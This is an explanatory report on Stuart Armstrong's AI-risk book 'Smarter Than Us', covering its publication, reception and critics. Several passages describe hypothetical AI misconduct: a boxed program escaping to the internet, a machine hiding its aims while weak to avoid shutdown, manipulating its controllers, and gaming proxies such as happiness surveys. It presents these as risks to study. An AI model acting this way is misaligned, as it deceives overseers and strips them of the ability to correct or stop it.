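# Stuart Armstrong's "Smarter Than Us" and its stories of machines that follow orders literally

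## The book and its place among early popular books on AI risk

*Smarter Than Us: The Rise of Machine Intelligence* is a short book by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), written for general readers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, commissioned it and published it in February 2014. Armstrong argues that a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, would do what people told it, and that this could be disastrously different from what they meant. To instruct such a machine safely, people would have to state exactly what they care about, and Armstrong thought nobody was close to being able to do so.

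The book came out between two longer and better-known ones on the same danger, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### Armstrong and MIRI

In 2014 Armstrong was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford that applied mathematics, philosophy and science to questions about humanity's prospects. In his author's note, reproduced in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he mentions an earlier career in mathematical and medical research. MIRI's page for *Smarter Than Us* (2014) lists his subjects as formal decision theory (the mathematics of how an agent should choose), the risks and possibilities of AI, the long-term potential of intelligent life, and anthropic probability (how to reason when one's own existence is part of the evidence).

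Armstrong already had ties to MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. He and MIRI's Kaj Sotala had studied 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. MIRI announced their paper in its *December 2012 Newsletter*, which includes a later warning that the findings rest on a dataset error. That same month, Armstrong helped with an Oxford conference on the impacts and risks of general AI, according to the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*.

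MIRI mainly did technical research, and it lacked a short text for people new to its ideas. Its two 2013 ebooks collected older writing. One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with MIRI's supporters, had been asking for years for introductions of increasing length, at roughly 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words. In its appeal for a title, *Help us name a short primer on AI risk!*, MIRI said Armstrong's book was meant to be accessible and free of jargon. A reader there asked whether the book would survey different viewpoints or keep to MIRI's own, and was told it would keep to MIRI's.

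Armstrong finished writing the book in late 2012, but for more than a year MIRI had no staff time to turn it into an ebook. During that time MIRI lost much of its faith in this kind of publication. In *2013 in Review*, a self-assessment of MIRI's outreach from January 2014, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, judged that explaining superintelligence directly to strangers had mostly failed. He had no specific evidence that talks at universities and technology companies had done anything beyond keeping existing supporters in touch. He thought new people were too unfamiliar with the ideas to grasp them through a conversation. Indirect routes worked better, and useful newcomers most often found MIRI through a Harry Potter fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there. Muehlhauser therefore expected to cut direct outreach further in 2014, but he listed *Smarter Than Us* as an exception.

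### Publication

The book's working title was "AI-Risk Primer". MIRI asked LessWrong readers for something catchier and received dozens of proposals, some serious and some joking, such as "Cogito Ergo Doom". A later survey, *Please vote for a title for an upcoming book*, included "Smarter than Us" and "Our Fragile Future" among the options.

MIRI announced the book's release on 17 February 2014, although Apple's store and Goodreads both date the book to 1 February. It was available as an EPUB, MOBI or PDF file from MIRI, or from the Amazon and Apple ebook stores. People who downloaded it from MIRI could pay what they wanted, including nothing. MIRI suggested $2.99 and put the proceeds towards its research. The book has a Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 3.0 licence, so anyone may copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit the author and share it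 under the same terms. MIRI also put the whole text online on a dedicated website.

MIRI did not originally plan a print edition. In the LessWrong thread that announced the book, *"Smarter than us" is out!*, several readers asked for one, partly because they thought strangers would trust paper more. The head of MIRI at the time, evidently Muehlhauser, replied that it would take hours of staff time and was about the twentieth most important decision of his week. He added that Bostrom's book was coming anyway, in hardback and "emblazoned with the word 'Oxford.'" Commenters then argued at length over whether self-publishing a paperback deceives readers, who may assume that an outside publisher has vetted it. MIRI later published a paperback anyway, which a later comment announces and Goodreads dates to 1 May 2014.

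### The eleven chapters

Armstrong argues that human-level AI is plausible and could become extremely powerful, that people must solve many problems in ethics and mathematics before they can program it safely, and that their present expertise falls far short. The chapters, as MIRI listed them before publication, follow that order. "Terminator versus the AI" and "Strength versus Intelligence" open the book with a story about the film robot and a contrast between muscle and brains. Armstrong writes that humans, who have no real armour or claws, owe their position to social, cultural and technological intelligence. "What Is Intelligence? Can We Achieve It Artificially?" and "How Powerful Could AIs Become?" discuss plausibility and power. "Talking to an Alien Mind" covers the difficulty of giving instructions. The next three chapters, "Our Values Are Complex and Fragile", "What, Precisely, Do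 We Really (Really) Want?" and "We Need to Get It All Exactly Right", make the main argument about values. The ninth chapter, "Listen to the Sound of Absent Experts", concerns the shortage of people who could do the work. "That's Where You Come In …", which follows "A Summary", appeals to the reader. One German reviewer on Goodreads described the whole book as an entertaining call for donations to AI risk research, an unkind description but a fairly accurate one, given who paid for the book.

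### Between Barrat and Bostrom

| | *Our Final Invention* | *Smarter Than Us* | *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | James Barrat, documentary maker | Stuart Armstrong, mathematician | Nick Bostrom, philosopher |
| Published | October 2013 | February 2014 | July 2014 |
| Publisher | Thomas Dunne Books | MIRI | Oxford University Press |
| Length | 336 pages | 51 pages (Apple's edition) | 352 pages |

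Armstrong had finished his text before Barrat's book appeared, although his own book was published later. The three authors also took different approaches. Barrat worked as a reporter, interviewing researchers, including Yudkowsky, and incorporating their views into a history of the field. In a Scientific American review titled *Our Final Invention* (2013), Seth Baum said that Barrat's book put the case for and against AI in clear, plain language. Baum also disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which Barrat discusses at length.

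Armstrong was a participant in the debate, and MIRI had paid him to set out one position. He used stories, jokes and film references, with hardly any technical detail. Bostrom, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote for readers willing to make an effort. He covered the possible routes to superintelligence, the motives a superintelligent machine might have, and the strategies for controlling it. MIRI called his book a scholarly monograph and counted its help promoting it as outreach to researchers.

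Readers who knew both Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly thought the two books made the same argument at different levels of detail. On Goodreads, one reviewer found Armstrong's book clearer but less detailed, and another thought it covered the same topics in less depth. A commenter in the LessWrong release thread was concerned about credibility and planned to wait for Bostrom's book before recommending anything to people outside the community, because an outsider would first ask who had published it.

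MIRI soon promoted the longer book, *Superintelligence*. In *MIRI's September Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2014) invited supporters to an online reading group on it, and MIRI hosted Bostrom at the University of California, Berkeley, during his book tour.

### Older stories of wishes granted to the letter

The plot behind Armstrong's argument is very old. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a father wishes for two hundred pounds and gets the money as compensation for his son's death. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the plot to machines in a 1960 article in *Science* on the consequences of automation. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Bostrom's version, from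 a 2003 paper, is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence with the single goal of making paperclips, which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Without malice, it pursues its goal exactly as stated, by whatever means score best and without the limits its author took for granted, a pattern this report calls literal optimization. Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) explains why better wording may not help. He imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, he asks for her to be far away from it, and an explosion throws her clear and kills her. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and every further fix leaves another gap. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless whatever grants it shares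 all of the wisher's values. Armstrong uses a burning building too, according to a 2016 Goodreads review. He seems to have left out the older tales, since another reviewer complained in 2015 that the chapter on what people really want doesn't mention Midas or the monkey's paw.

### Reception

No major newspaper or magazine appears to have reviewed *Smarter Than Us*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of MIRI, reviewed it for *H+ Magazine*, a small futurist publication. By comparison, *The Economist*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* all reviewed Bostrom's book within weeks. The evidence about Armstrong's readers comes mostly from LessWrong and Goodreads, from people interested enough to post.

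LessWrong readers welcomed the book warmly, more for its usefulness than for its ideas. The commenter who wanted introductions in four sizes called it "the short-book-length overview we need" and promised to send people to it. Another, who did not accept all of MIRI's arguments, called it the briefest cogent summary he had seen and said he would now give it to anyone who asked. When a commenter asked what a regular LessWrong reader would get out of it, someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that the book gave the usual arguments in a concise and readable form. One reader found nothing new in it but was glad that a book for complete beginners existed.

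In April 2026 the book had 396 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.77 out of 5, and 33 written reviews. About 64 per cent of the ratings were four or five stars, and about 8 per cent were one or two. Some of the earliest reviewers already knew the arguments. One, a self-described LessWrong veteran, wrote in March 2014 that she had learned little but would recommend the book to a newcomer. Later reviewers seem closer to the audience MIRI had in mind. They often praise the book's brevity, which is also the most common complaint. Two call it a pamphlet. A reviewer in April 2024 thought it too short to argue convincingly for such bold conclusions, but still a good introduction after ten years.

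Sales are a poor measure of the book's readership, because anyone could get it for free. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser reported that all its ebooks together brought in about $7,000 that year, compared with more than $1.2 million in donations. He also wrote that public discussion of MIRI's concerns had grown enormously during 2014, and he gave most of the credit to Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and two newer organisations working on catastrophic risks. He now called Bostrom's book the best available summary of the problem. *Smarter Than Us* appears in the review only in a list of the year's outreach.

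*Smarter Than Us* soon faced competition as the short introduction to AI risk. Early in 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a two-part series on superintelligence on his site *Wait But Why*, and the first part had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out. The person who posted the series to a forum for effective altruists, under the title *The AI revolution*, called Armstrong's essays and those of Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser extremely useful, but expected Urban's articles to become the usual popular introduction. In March 2016 a Goodreads reviewer gave Armstrong's book three stars, calling it factual and concise, but recommended Urban's series instead. MIRI still offers the book and lets readers pay whatever they choose, including nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, lists it in its book guide.

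## Armstrong's case: a powerful machine does what it is told, not what is meant

*Smarter Than Us* opens with a short story about a Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. The robot's mission is to destroy a program on a laptop. It checks the program's code, finds that the program cannot lie, and connects the program to the internet.

The Terminator could crush the laptop in a second, but its strength is irrelevant. The program has no body and needs someone else to give it a way of acting on the world, which the Terminator does. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Armstrong calls such a robot "nothing but an armed and armored bear". He thinks people fear it because it resembles the predators their ancestors feared, when they should fear something that can outdo them in intelligence, their own advantage. He later posted a two-page version of his argument, *AI risk, executive summary*,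 on LessWrong, where a reader objected that the films already have an intelligent villain, the computer Skynet. That is true, but Armstrong was attacking the popular image of the films, which is the robot.

When the Terminator checks the program's code, it verifies only that the program makes true statements, then treats this as proof that the program is safe in general. But an honest program can still choose which true statements to make, and its honesty doesn't show what it would do with a network connection. Researchers call keeping a dangerous program isolated "boxing", and in the story the guard itself ends that isolation. One commenter on the summary thought boxing insufficient but very necessary.

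### The argument in five steps

Armstrong wrote the summary for journalists soon after the book came out. He then reused most of it in an essay for the news site The Conversation: Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, gives the fullest short account of his reasoning. Together with the passages from the book, the two texts yield this argument:

1. Intelligence gives power, so a machine far more intelligent than people could become far more powerful than they are.
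2. A goal that is harmless in a weak system can become dangerous in a strong one, because power adds new ways of reaching it.
3. Human orders carry limits that nobody states, since other people take them for granted.
4. A machine could understand those limits perfectly and still have no motivation to respect them.
5. People must therefore specify the limits themselves, completely and without error, and this would take much of moral philosophy.

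### From intelligence to power

Armstrong defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That makes it almost true by definition that intelligence brings power, so the main question is whether a machine could have such a broad ability.

His main evidence is a comparison with chimpanzees. The human brain, Armstrong writes, is not much bigger than theirs, yet humans number several billion and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and use basic wooden tools. A human brain is actually about three times as large, so he understates the difference, but the gap in power is much wider. He adds that computers tend to go quickly from human level to far beyond it, as they did in long division and chess. An AI that was pure software could also copy itself, train the copies at high speed and network them into a committee of experts.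 He thinks it could then gain power in many ways, such as by predicting the stock market, hacking most of the world's computers, manipulating people through personal assistants, or running economies so well that everyone came to depend on it.

According to a passage from the book on Goodreads, superhuman ability in just one area (social skill, technological development or economics) would quite likely be enough for an AI to dominate the world. Armstrong also expects any of these abilities to become superhuman soon after reaching human level. He concludes that programming even one of them into a computer would put the world under "AIs or AI-empowered humans". The second group poses a different danger, because people could dominate the world with machines that obey them. The rest of his argument is about machines with the wrong goals.

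Some readers of *AI risk, executive summary* doubted that intelligence brings power at all. One pointed out that the Soviet leaders, by most accounts no geniuses, had little trouble controlling world-class physicists. Someone, apparently Armstrong, answered that smarts and cunning tend to win in politics, and gave Stalin, Pinochet and Mugabe as examples. The objector thought ruthlessness mattered more. Armstrong's definition of intelligence can account for the physicists, because they lacked the ability to achieve their goals in that environment. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that one superhuman skill would be enough, because they were technically brilliant.

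The same reply listed Go among the barriers machines had already broken. Other commenters corrected this, since the best programs of the time still needed a handicap of about four stones against a top professional. The claim became true soon afterward, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Armstrong wrote that AIs might never become so powerful, and that powerful ones might not be dangerous, but that both the power and the danger were likely enough to take seriously. A commenter noticed that the summary is hedged at the start and end but not in the middle, which uses "the AI would" in place of "the AI might".

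### Orders and their unstated limits

Power does no harm if the machine uses it for something good. Armstrong's examples show how a machine could do harm while pursuing an ordinary, well-meant goal. The intelligent spam filter and the happiness maximizer come from his essay for The Conversation. The order to keep people safe and happy comes from a trade press article, HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*.

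| Order | Literal solution | Unstated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the number of spam messages people receive | Kill all spammers, shut down the internet, or kill everyone | Leave people alive and their other messages alone |
| Increase happiness, as surveys measure it | Publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy | Improve people's lives, not just their answers |
| Increase happiness, as a chemical marker in the brain measures it | Forcibly inject everyone with the marker | Do not tamper with people's brains to raise the reading |
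| Keep humans safe and happy | "Entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips" | Leave people free to live their lives |

Armstrong spells out only the limit against killing everyone. The others are easy to supply, which illustrates his point that people fill them in without noticing.

An ordinary spam filter has the same goal as the murderous one. The goal looks safe only because the ordinary filter can do nothing except sort messages. A more powerful filter can do many other things, and if it simply picks the highest-scoring action, it will choose one of those whenever it scores better than sorting. Killing everyone would score better, because sorting always lets some spam through and nobody would be left to receive any.

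The happiness examples also show the problem with using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Nobody can measure happiness directly, so the order refers to survey answers or a chemical. Publicly executing unhappy people raises the survey average by removing them from it, and presumably also by frightening the survivors into saying they are happy. The measured result improves while people's lives get much worse. Later AI systems have also followed the literal wording of their tasks in unintended ways, though with far smaller consequences.

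In the book, Armstrong claims that an AI would also have to change our preferences to best achieve its goal. Suppose its goal is to give people what they want. It could give them what they want now, which may be expensive or impossible, or it could make them want something easy to provide. Unless the goal rules out the second method, the machine has no reason to avoid it. But a rule against all influence would go too far, because teaching, advice and honest argument also change people's preferences. The designer would need to say which changes are acceptable.

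Armstrong generalizes from such cases to the claim that most possible goals become dangerous when an AI is too powerful. This claim is less informative than the examples, because no developer will choose a goal at random from all the possible ones. The spam filter example is more worrying because a sensible person might give that order. But its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the machine optimizes a single score and nothing else.

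### Understanding does not bring motivation

In *AI risk, executive summary*, Armstrong allows that an AI clever enough to kill every spammer may have "a perfect understanding" of what its programmers meant by the order. But it has no motivation to follow the spirit of their instructions, because its motivation comes from what they actually wrote. A tax adviser can likewise know exactly what the legislature intended and use the loophole anyway.

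The theory behind this is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the idea that an artificial agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both in theory and in the physical world. His theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI takes a reward signal as given and works out which actions will bring the most reward, using the same method whether the reward comes from curing diseases or making paperclips.

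This argument is about what is possible. If it succeeds, we cannot infer from a machine's intelligence that it is kind. The argument leaves open how likely developers are to build an intelligent machine with a terrible goal, and whether the methods that teach a machine to understand people would also affect its goals.

Armstrong argues that better understanding could even make a badly designed machine more dangerous. The machine would realise that its makers would turn it off if they knew what it would do with more power, and that it could not achieve its goal once it was off. He therefore expects it to hide its tendencies while it is weak and to assure everyone that all is well. According to the summary, a dangerous AI would thus try to seem safe in any controlled training setting. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of safety, since safe and dangerous machines would both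 behave well.

One commenter found it inconsistent for Armstrong to say that the AI has only the motivations people program into it, and then to worry about a motivation to lie that nobody programmed. But the AI would lie as a means to its programmed goal. Similarly, a chess program doesn't have to be told to value its queen for its own sake. It protects the queen because losing it usually means losing the game. The argument does require a machine that knows it can be turned off and plans far enough ahead for this to matter. Armstrong's spam filter would therefore need to plan for the long term as well as classify email well.

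### How much people would have to specify

If a machine will not respect limits that people leave unsaid, people have to state them. The problem of value specification is how to state what people care about precisely enough for a machine to act on it safely. Armstrong writes that to solve it, "we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy" (quoted on Goodreads).

Armstrong says that adding "and don't kill everyone" to the spam filter's instructions is surprisingly hard to do precisely. A ban on any action that leads to a death would paralyse a powerful machine, since large decisions about roads, medicine or food always affect who dies. A ban on only intentional killing would still allow any number of deaths as side effects. Neither ban would prevent the concrete coffins, because everybody in them stays alive.

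MIRI had made a similar case before. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm used a series of "intuition pumps" from moral philosophy (thought experiments that draw out a reader's judgements) to argue that what we want is difficult to specify. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, later called their paper flawed because it conflated two claims. The first, which he names the indifference thesis, is that an AI could harm people without being hostile to them, just by not caring about some of the things they care about. The second is that human values are especially hard to specify.

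Armstrong needs both claims, and his examples mostly support the one about indifference. A spam filter that ignores human life is dangerous even if it would have been easy to mention human life in its instructions. His main evidence for the claim about difficulty is that philosophers have tried for millennia to define human value and flourishing without success. This is suggestive, but philosophers look for a theory that explains every case, including the strangest ones. People who disagree completely about the theory still agree that a spam filter should not kill anyone, so a safe machine might need much less than a finished theory. Armstrong would presumably answer that a superintelligence would create strange cases of its own, far outside the situations in which people agree.

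Even a finished theory would have to become a working program, and Armstrong considers humans very poor programmers. Their brains evolved to understand other people, and he compares learning to program with learning to speak to an alien mind. The best human software, he writes, has about one error in every ten thousand lines. Most bugs in ordinary software are a nuisance that somebody fixes later. Armstrong expects fewer chances to fix an AI's bugs, because people would hand over more and more decisions until they were involved in only a few. By then the AI could predict their moves and manipulate whoever was nominally in control.

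This is also why he thinks copying the morals of a decent person would not be enough. An AI would have to be "much, much more moral than us", because no human has ever held so much power. Other people, the law and lack of ability limit the damage that a person with ordinary failings can do. None of these would restrain a superintelligence, so the same failings could be catastrophic. The standard is this high only if the machine gets that much power, and a lower one could be enough for a machine with a narrower role.

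Armstrong was interested in partial solutions. In a comment quoted in *"Smarter than us" is out!*, the LessWrong thread on the book's release, he said he expected the methods of analytic philosophy to break the problem into smaller ones, solve some of these at least partly, show which holes remain, and expose the hidden assumptions in naive proposals. His list of smaller problems includes keeping an AI's goals stable, modelling fuzzy concepts such as "human being", and "reduced impact", or designs that limit how much an AI changes the world. Only some of this is moral philosophy. If reduced impact worked, a machine could be fairly safe with little information about what makes life good.

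### Fragility of value

The demand for completeness rests on a further claim, made in MIRI's announcement in the same thread, that human values are fragile. According to the announcement, getting a single piece wrong would in some cases leave roughly 0% of the intended value instead of 99%. For example, a machine with a faulty definition of consciousness might fill the future with beings that act joyful but feel nothing.

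Fragility of value is the claim that leaving out or misdefining one part of human values can destroy nearly all the worth of the outcome. A toy calculation, which does not come from the book, makes this claim easier to assess. Suppose a society spreads 100 units of resources evenly over ten goods, such as health, friendship and art, so that each gets 10. An optimizer then takes over with instructions that mention only nine of them. It gives nothing to the tenth, because every unit spent there could raise the score elsewhere, and each of the other nine gets about 11.1. How much worth is lost depends on how the goods combine into a total.

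| Total value | Ten goods | Nine goods | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the square roots | 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6 | 9 × √(100/9) = 30 | 95% |
| Product | 10¹⁰ | (100/9)⁹ × 0 = 0 | 0% |

With the sum of square roots, each extra unit of a good adds a little less than the one before, but more of one good can make up for the absence of another. This makes value robust, and an optimizer that pursued only one of the ten goods would still preserve 32% of the total. With the product, no amount of the other nine can compensate for a missing good, and even a severe shortage of one good destroys most of the value. If one good had a single unit and the others shared the remaining 99 equally, only about 24% of the value would survive.

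The contrast between 0% and 99% therefore requires goods that cannot replace one another. Consciousness is a plausible example, because almost everything else seems to need it to have any worth. If nobody felt joy, there would be no joy at all. The concrete coffins also suggest that some goods are irreplaceable. Their occupants have safety and a kind of happiness. If these were two of the ten goods, the sum of square roots would put that future at 45% of the ideal one, which almost everyone would find too high.

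Other values look much more replaceable. A future without opera would be poorer, but people could still love other music. So the title of Armstrong's eighth chapter, "We Need to Get It All Exactly Right", is a stronger claim than these examples justify. They support getting the indispensable values right and tolerating some mistakes about the rest. Someone would still have to know which values are indispensable before the machine took over, including any that people have never thought to mention because they have never had to do without them.

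## The critics' case: an intelligent machine would not take orders so literally

Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone would have to draw up such a list of values in advance. Through an open-source project called OpenCog, he was trying to build a general AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He had argued with MIRI's staff for years. His review of Armstrong's book, "Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy", appeared in *H+ Magazine* on 28 February 2014. A commenter posted extracts under a hostile blog post, *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), and introduced them as more propaganda from the usual suspects.

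Goertzel called the book an "elegant little booklet" and was pleased that it avoided the insider vocabulary common around MIRI, but he found some of its core ideas "highly unrealistic". He took Armstrong to believe that philosophers could save the world by formalizing human values for programmers to build into a machine. "I really doubt it!" he wrote. He placed Armstrong among those who want to build a superintelligence only if it is provably friendly to humans and will stay friendly while it rewrites itself. Goertzel's reading was fair to the book, since Armstrong had written that people need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy.

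### Goertzel's alternative: a machine with an upbringing

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, had already debated the alternative of teaching a machine. Goertzel expected OpenCog, then about half built, to become "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" once complete. People would have to educate it roughly as parents and teachers educate a child, and he thought this teaching would matter as much as the programming. The machine would start with goals that looked friendly and a broadly human-like way of thinking, and people would then raise it "in a caring way" and bring it into society.

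He offered this plan as an answer to an argument he kept hearing from MIRI. In 2010 Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, gave a guest lecture in a class that Goertzel taught with his father at Rutgers University. As Goertzel remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds had practically no chance of being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then argued only that the risk was not zero.

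Goertzel's reply shows that the random-mind argument cannot prove a good upbringing would fail, but not that such an upbringing would work. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the view Salamon expressed, at least not to his satisfaction, and he promised to write up whatever he ended up believing. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

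They also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could keep a ridiculous goal. Goertzel's example was the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, which he called stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own standards, and that a machine with this goal would be unlikely to change it. Goertzel's more useful argument was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligent system probably runs partly on processes that no stated goal controls, and its goals may drift. If experience could also change its top-level goals, he thought it very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse one. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this and complained that MIRI had none for the opposite view.

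A machine that drifts away from Mickey Mouse may not drift towards human values, though. Goertzel came close to admitting this three years later in *Superintelligence*, a long essay on Bostrom's book of the same name (Goertzel, 2015). He agreed that an AI free to modify itself would probably stop pursuing its original goals, and partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He mostly rejected only the further claim that this would quite likely end the human race. By his account, then, teaching could determine a machine's original goals but might have much less influence on its later ones. He hoped that machines built to be cooperative would stay open to feedback.

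The essay also discusses literal-minded machines, whose behaviour Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation". A machine told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins. If told to do so without touching those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel thought such examples refuted "certain simplistic approaches", in which programmers give the machine an explicit formula to maximize. A different kind of system might absorb complex values from its dealings with people, without anybody summarizing them in a sentence. He acknowledged that such a system could still learn the wrong lessons, or behave well while weak and turn on people later. He saw no reason to expect the second outcome and suggested studying it in experiments with machines below human level.

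### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong replied beneath the review that he expected analytic methods to do four things: break the problem into smaller ones, solve some of them, show clearly where the gaps were, and expose hidden assumptions in rival proposals. He did not list saving the world among his expectations. The smaller problems also included what makes a machine an agent, how it should model the physical universe, and whether different goals converge. He hoped for solutions general enough to add to any AI design.

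This is a good defence of philosophy as a research tool. Goertzel's plan assumes that a machine which behaves as its teachers want has also taken on the values they meant to teach, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong wanted to expose. Someone could examine that assumption, and perhaps improve OpenCog, without a finished moral theory. But Armstrong asks for far less in the list than in the book. His four items would be worth having even if nobody ever got human values "all exactly right", the standard set in his chapter title.

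Goertzel added a response to the end of his review. Armstrong seems to have replied with a sigh that he would have to get round to that point, although he had already addressed it several times.

### Loosemore's incoherent nanny

Goertzel thought the machines in these stories were unlikely, but Richard Loosemore (2014), of Wells College in New York State, argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that they made no sense at all. He took his title from an article in *The New Yorker* in which Gary Marcus suggested that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In MIRI's version, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Armstrong's concrete coffins are a similar example.

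Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know its own limits. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it must cut its searches short when resources run out.
2. It would therefore know that its reasoning sometimes leads to false conclusions.
3. When its makers tell it that the dopamine plan is the product of a design error, it has good evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
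4. The story works only if the machine replies "I don't care" and carries on.

Loosemore called the assumption behind the fourth step the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, nothing can make it doubt the reasoning that led there. He thought no coherent intelligence could act on the doctrine while knowing that its reasoning was fallible.

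Loosemore blamed the doctrine on a particular picture of AI, a logic engine with explicit goal statements and a number to maximize. His alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another until together they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system would have no single definition of happiness that could fail. Its decision would draw on everything it had learned about people, and nearly all of that would count against the drip. He pointed out that nobody had built a general AI of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion human beings were already swarm systems. He also expected a logical machine to detect its contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm. This prediction is the weakest part of the paper because it assumes that the machine would resolve the contradiction in the way its makers would prefer.

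Loosemore had a better point about safeguards. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's goals against what its programmers intended. He worried that a machine designed to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains if that was easier than pleasing them. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. His objection holds if the rule forbids every action until the programmers approve it, since that would also forbid the rewiring. But the rule in Yudkowsky's example only awards points for approval, so it doesn't forbid the rewiring.

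### The genie's first version

In a 2013 LessWrong essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument. The title repeats a claim Armstrong shared, that a machine can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Bensinger's main addition is about timing.

Programmers write the goals of a first version, which he calls the seed, when neither they nor the seed understand human values well. The seed might improve itself into a superintelligence that understands those values better than people do, but it would choose each improvement according to the goals it already had. Nobody can ask the finished superintelligence how to write the seed. Programmers also could not simply tell the seed to become friendly once it was clever enough, because they would have to give it a criterion of friendliness,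 and that criterion would contain their own mistakes.

Bensinger also doubted that "do what we mean" was easier to program than "do what is good". A machine may need to work out much of what people want before it can work out what they mean. He thought that code that made a machine care about its makers' true intentions would be a solution to the problem, not a way around it. Loosemore could accept that last point and still say that the solution might come with any competent design.

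Loosemore later posted a version of his paper on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. A reader responding to the part headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identified the disagreement more exactly, arguing that the machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still not treat its goal as something that could be mistaken. If the nanny's goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a state extracted from training data, its makers can correct its beliefs about chemistry, but they cannot show it that the goal is false, because a goal is not a belief.

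This distinction separates Armstrong's examples into two kinds. An order to keep people safe and happy leaves the machine to work out what "happy" means. If it decides the word means being kept on heroin in a concrete coffin, it has misunderstood, and everyone's protests are evidence of that. Loosemore's objection holds in this case, provided the machine's goal really is to do what the order means. An order to raise a chemical marker in the brain leaves almost nothing to interpret. The protests show that the programmers wanted something else, but the machine can believe this and keep injecting people without contradiction. So the objection applies to a machine that takes instructions in ordinary language, as language models now do, but not to one that maximizes a fixed measurement.

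### Which thesis the objection reaches

Sotala at first missed Loosemore's point, partly because Loosemore attributed to MIRI's side an AI design that Sotala knew it was not assuming. After long discussions in a Facebook group, Sotala accepted the criticism and restated it without the theory of logical machines. In his version, developers would train an AI on increasingly open-ended requests, such as stacking one block on another, turning off the lights, writing a sonnet, and explaining why a different phrase would not fit the sonnet's first line. Each task requires some grasp of what the programmer has in mind. A machine that took "maximize human happiness" to mean a dopamine drip would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block.

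Stories about literal machines are poor evidence that human values are especially hard to give to a machine, because most concepts, not only happiness, are complicated and depend on context. Sotala calls this claim about human values the Difficulty Thesis. The objection weakens Muehlhauser and Helm's argument for the thesis, and Armstrong's too. Loosemore's objection does not apply to the Indifference Thesis, that a machine need not be hostile to be dangerous. People pave over ant nests because they want the land, and a better understanding of ants would not necessarily stop them.

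Sotala kept a weaker version of the Difficulty Thesis, that machines will find human values harder to learn and internalize than most other concepts. His main reason was that examples of good behaviour may not show how to behave in new situations. He described someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who had long believed that people cried as a conscious strategy to win sympathy, yet who was socially successful, even charismatic. A machine might likewise behave correctly while holding quite different assumptions. It might also learn good behaviour only as a way to avoid punishment, and abandon it once nobody could punish it. Its values might also differ from people's because its needs do. For example, a machine that doesn't eat could come to value a cow's life as highly as a person's much sooner than meat-eaters would.

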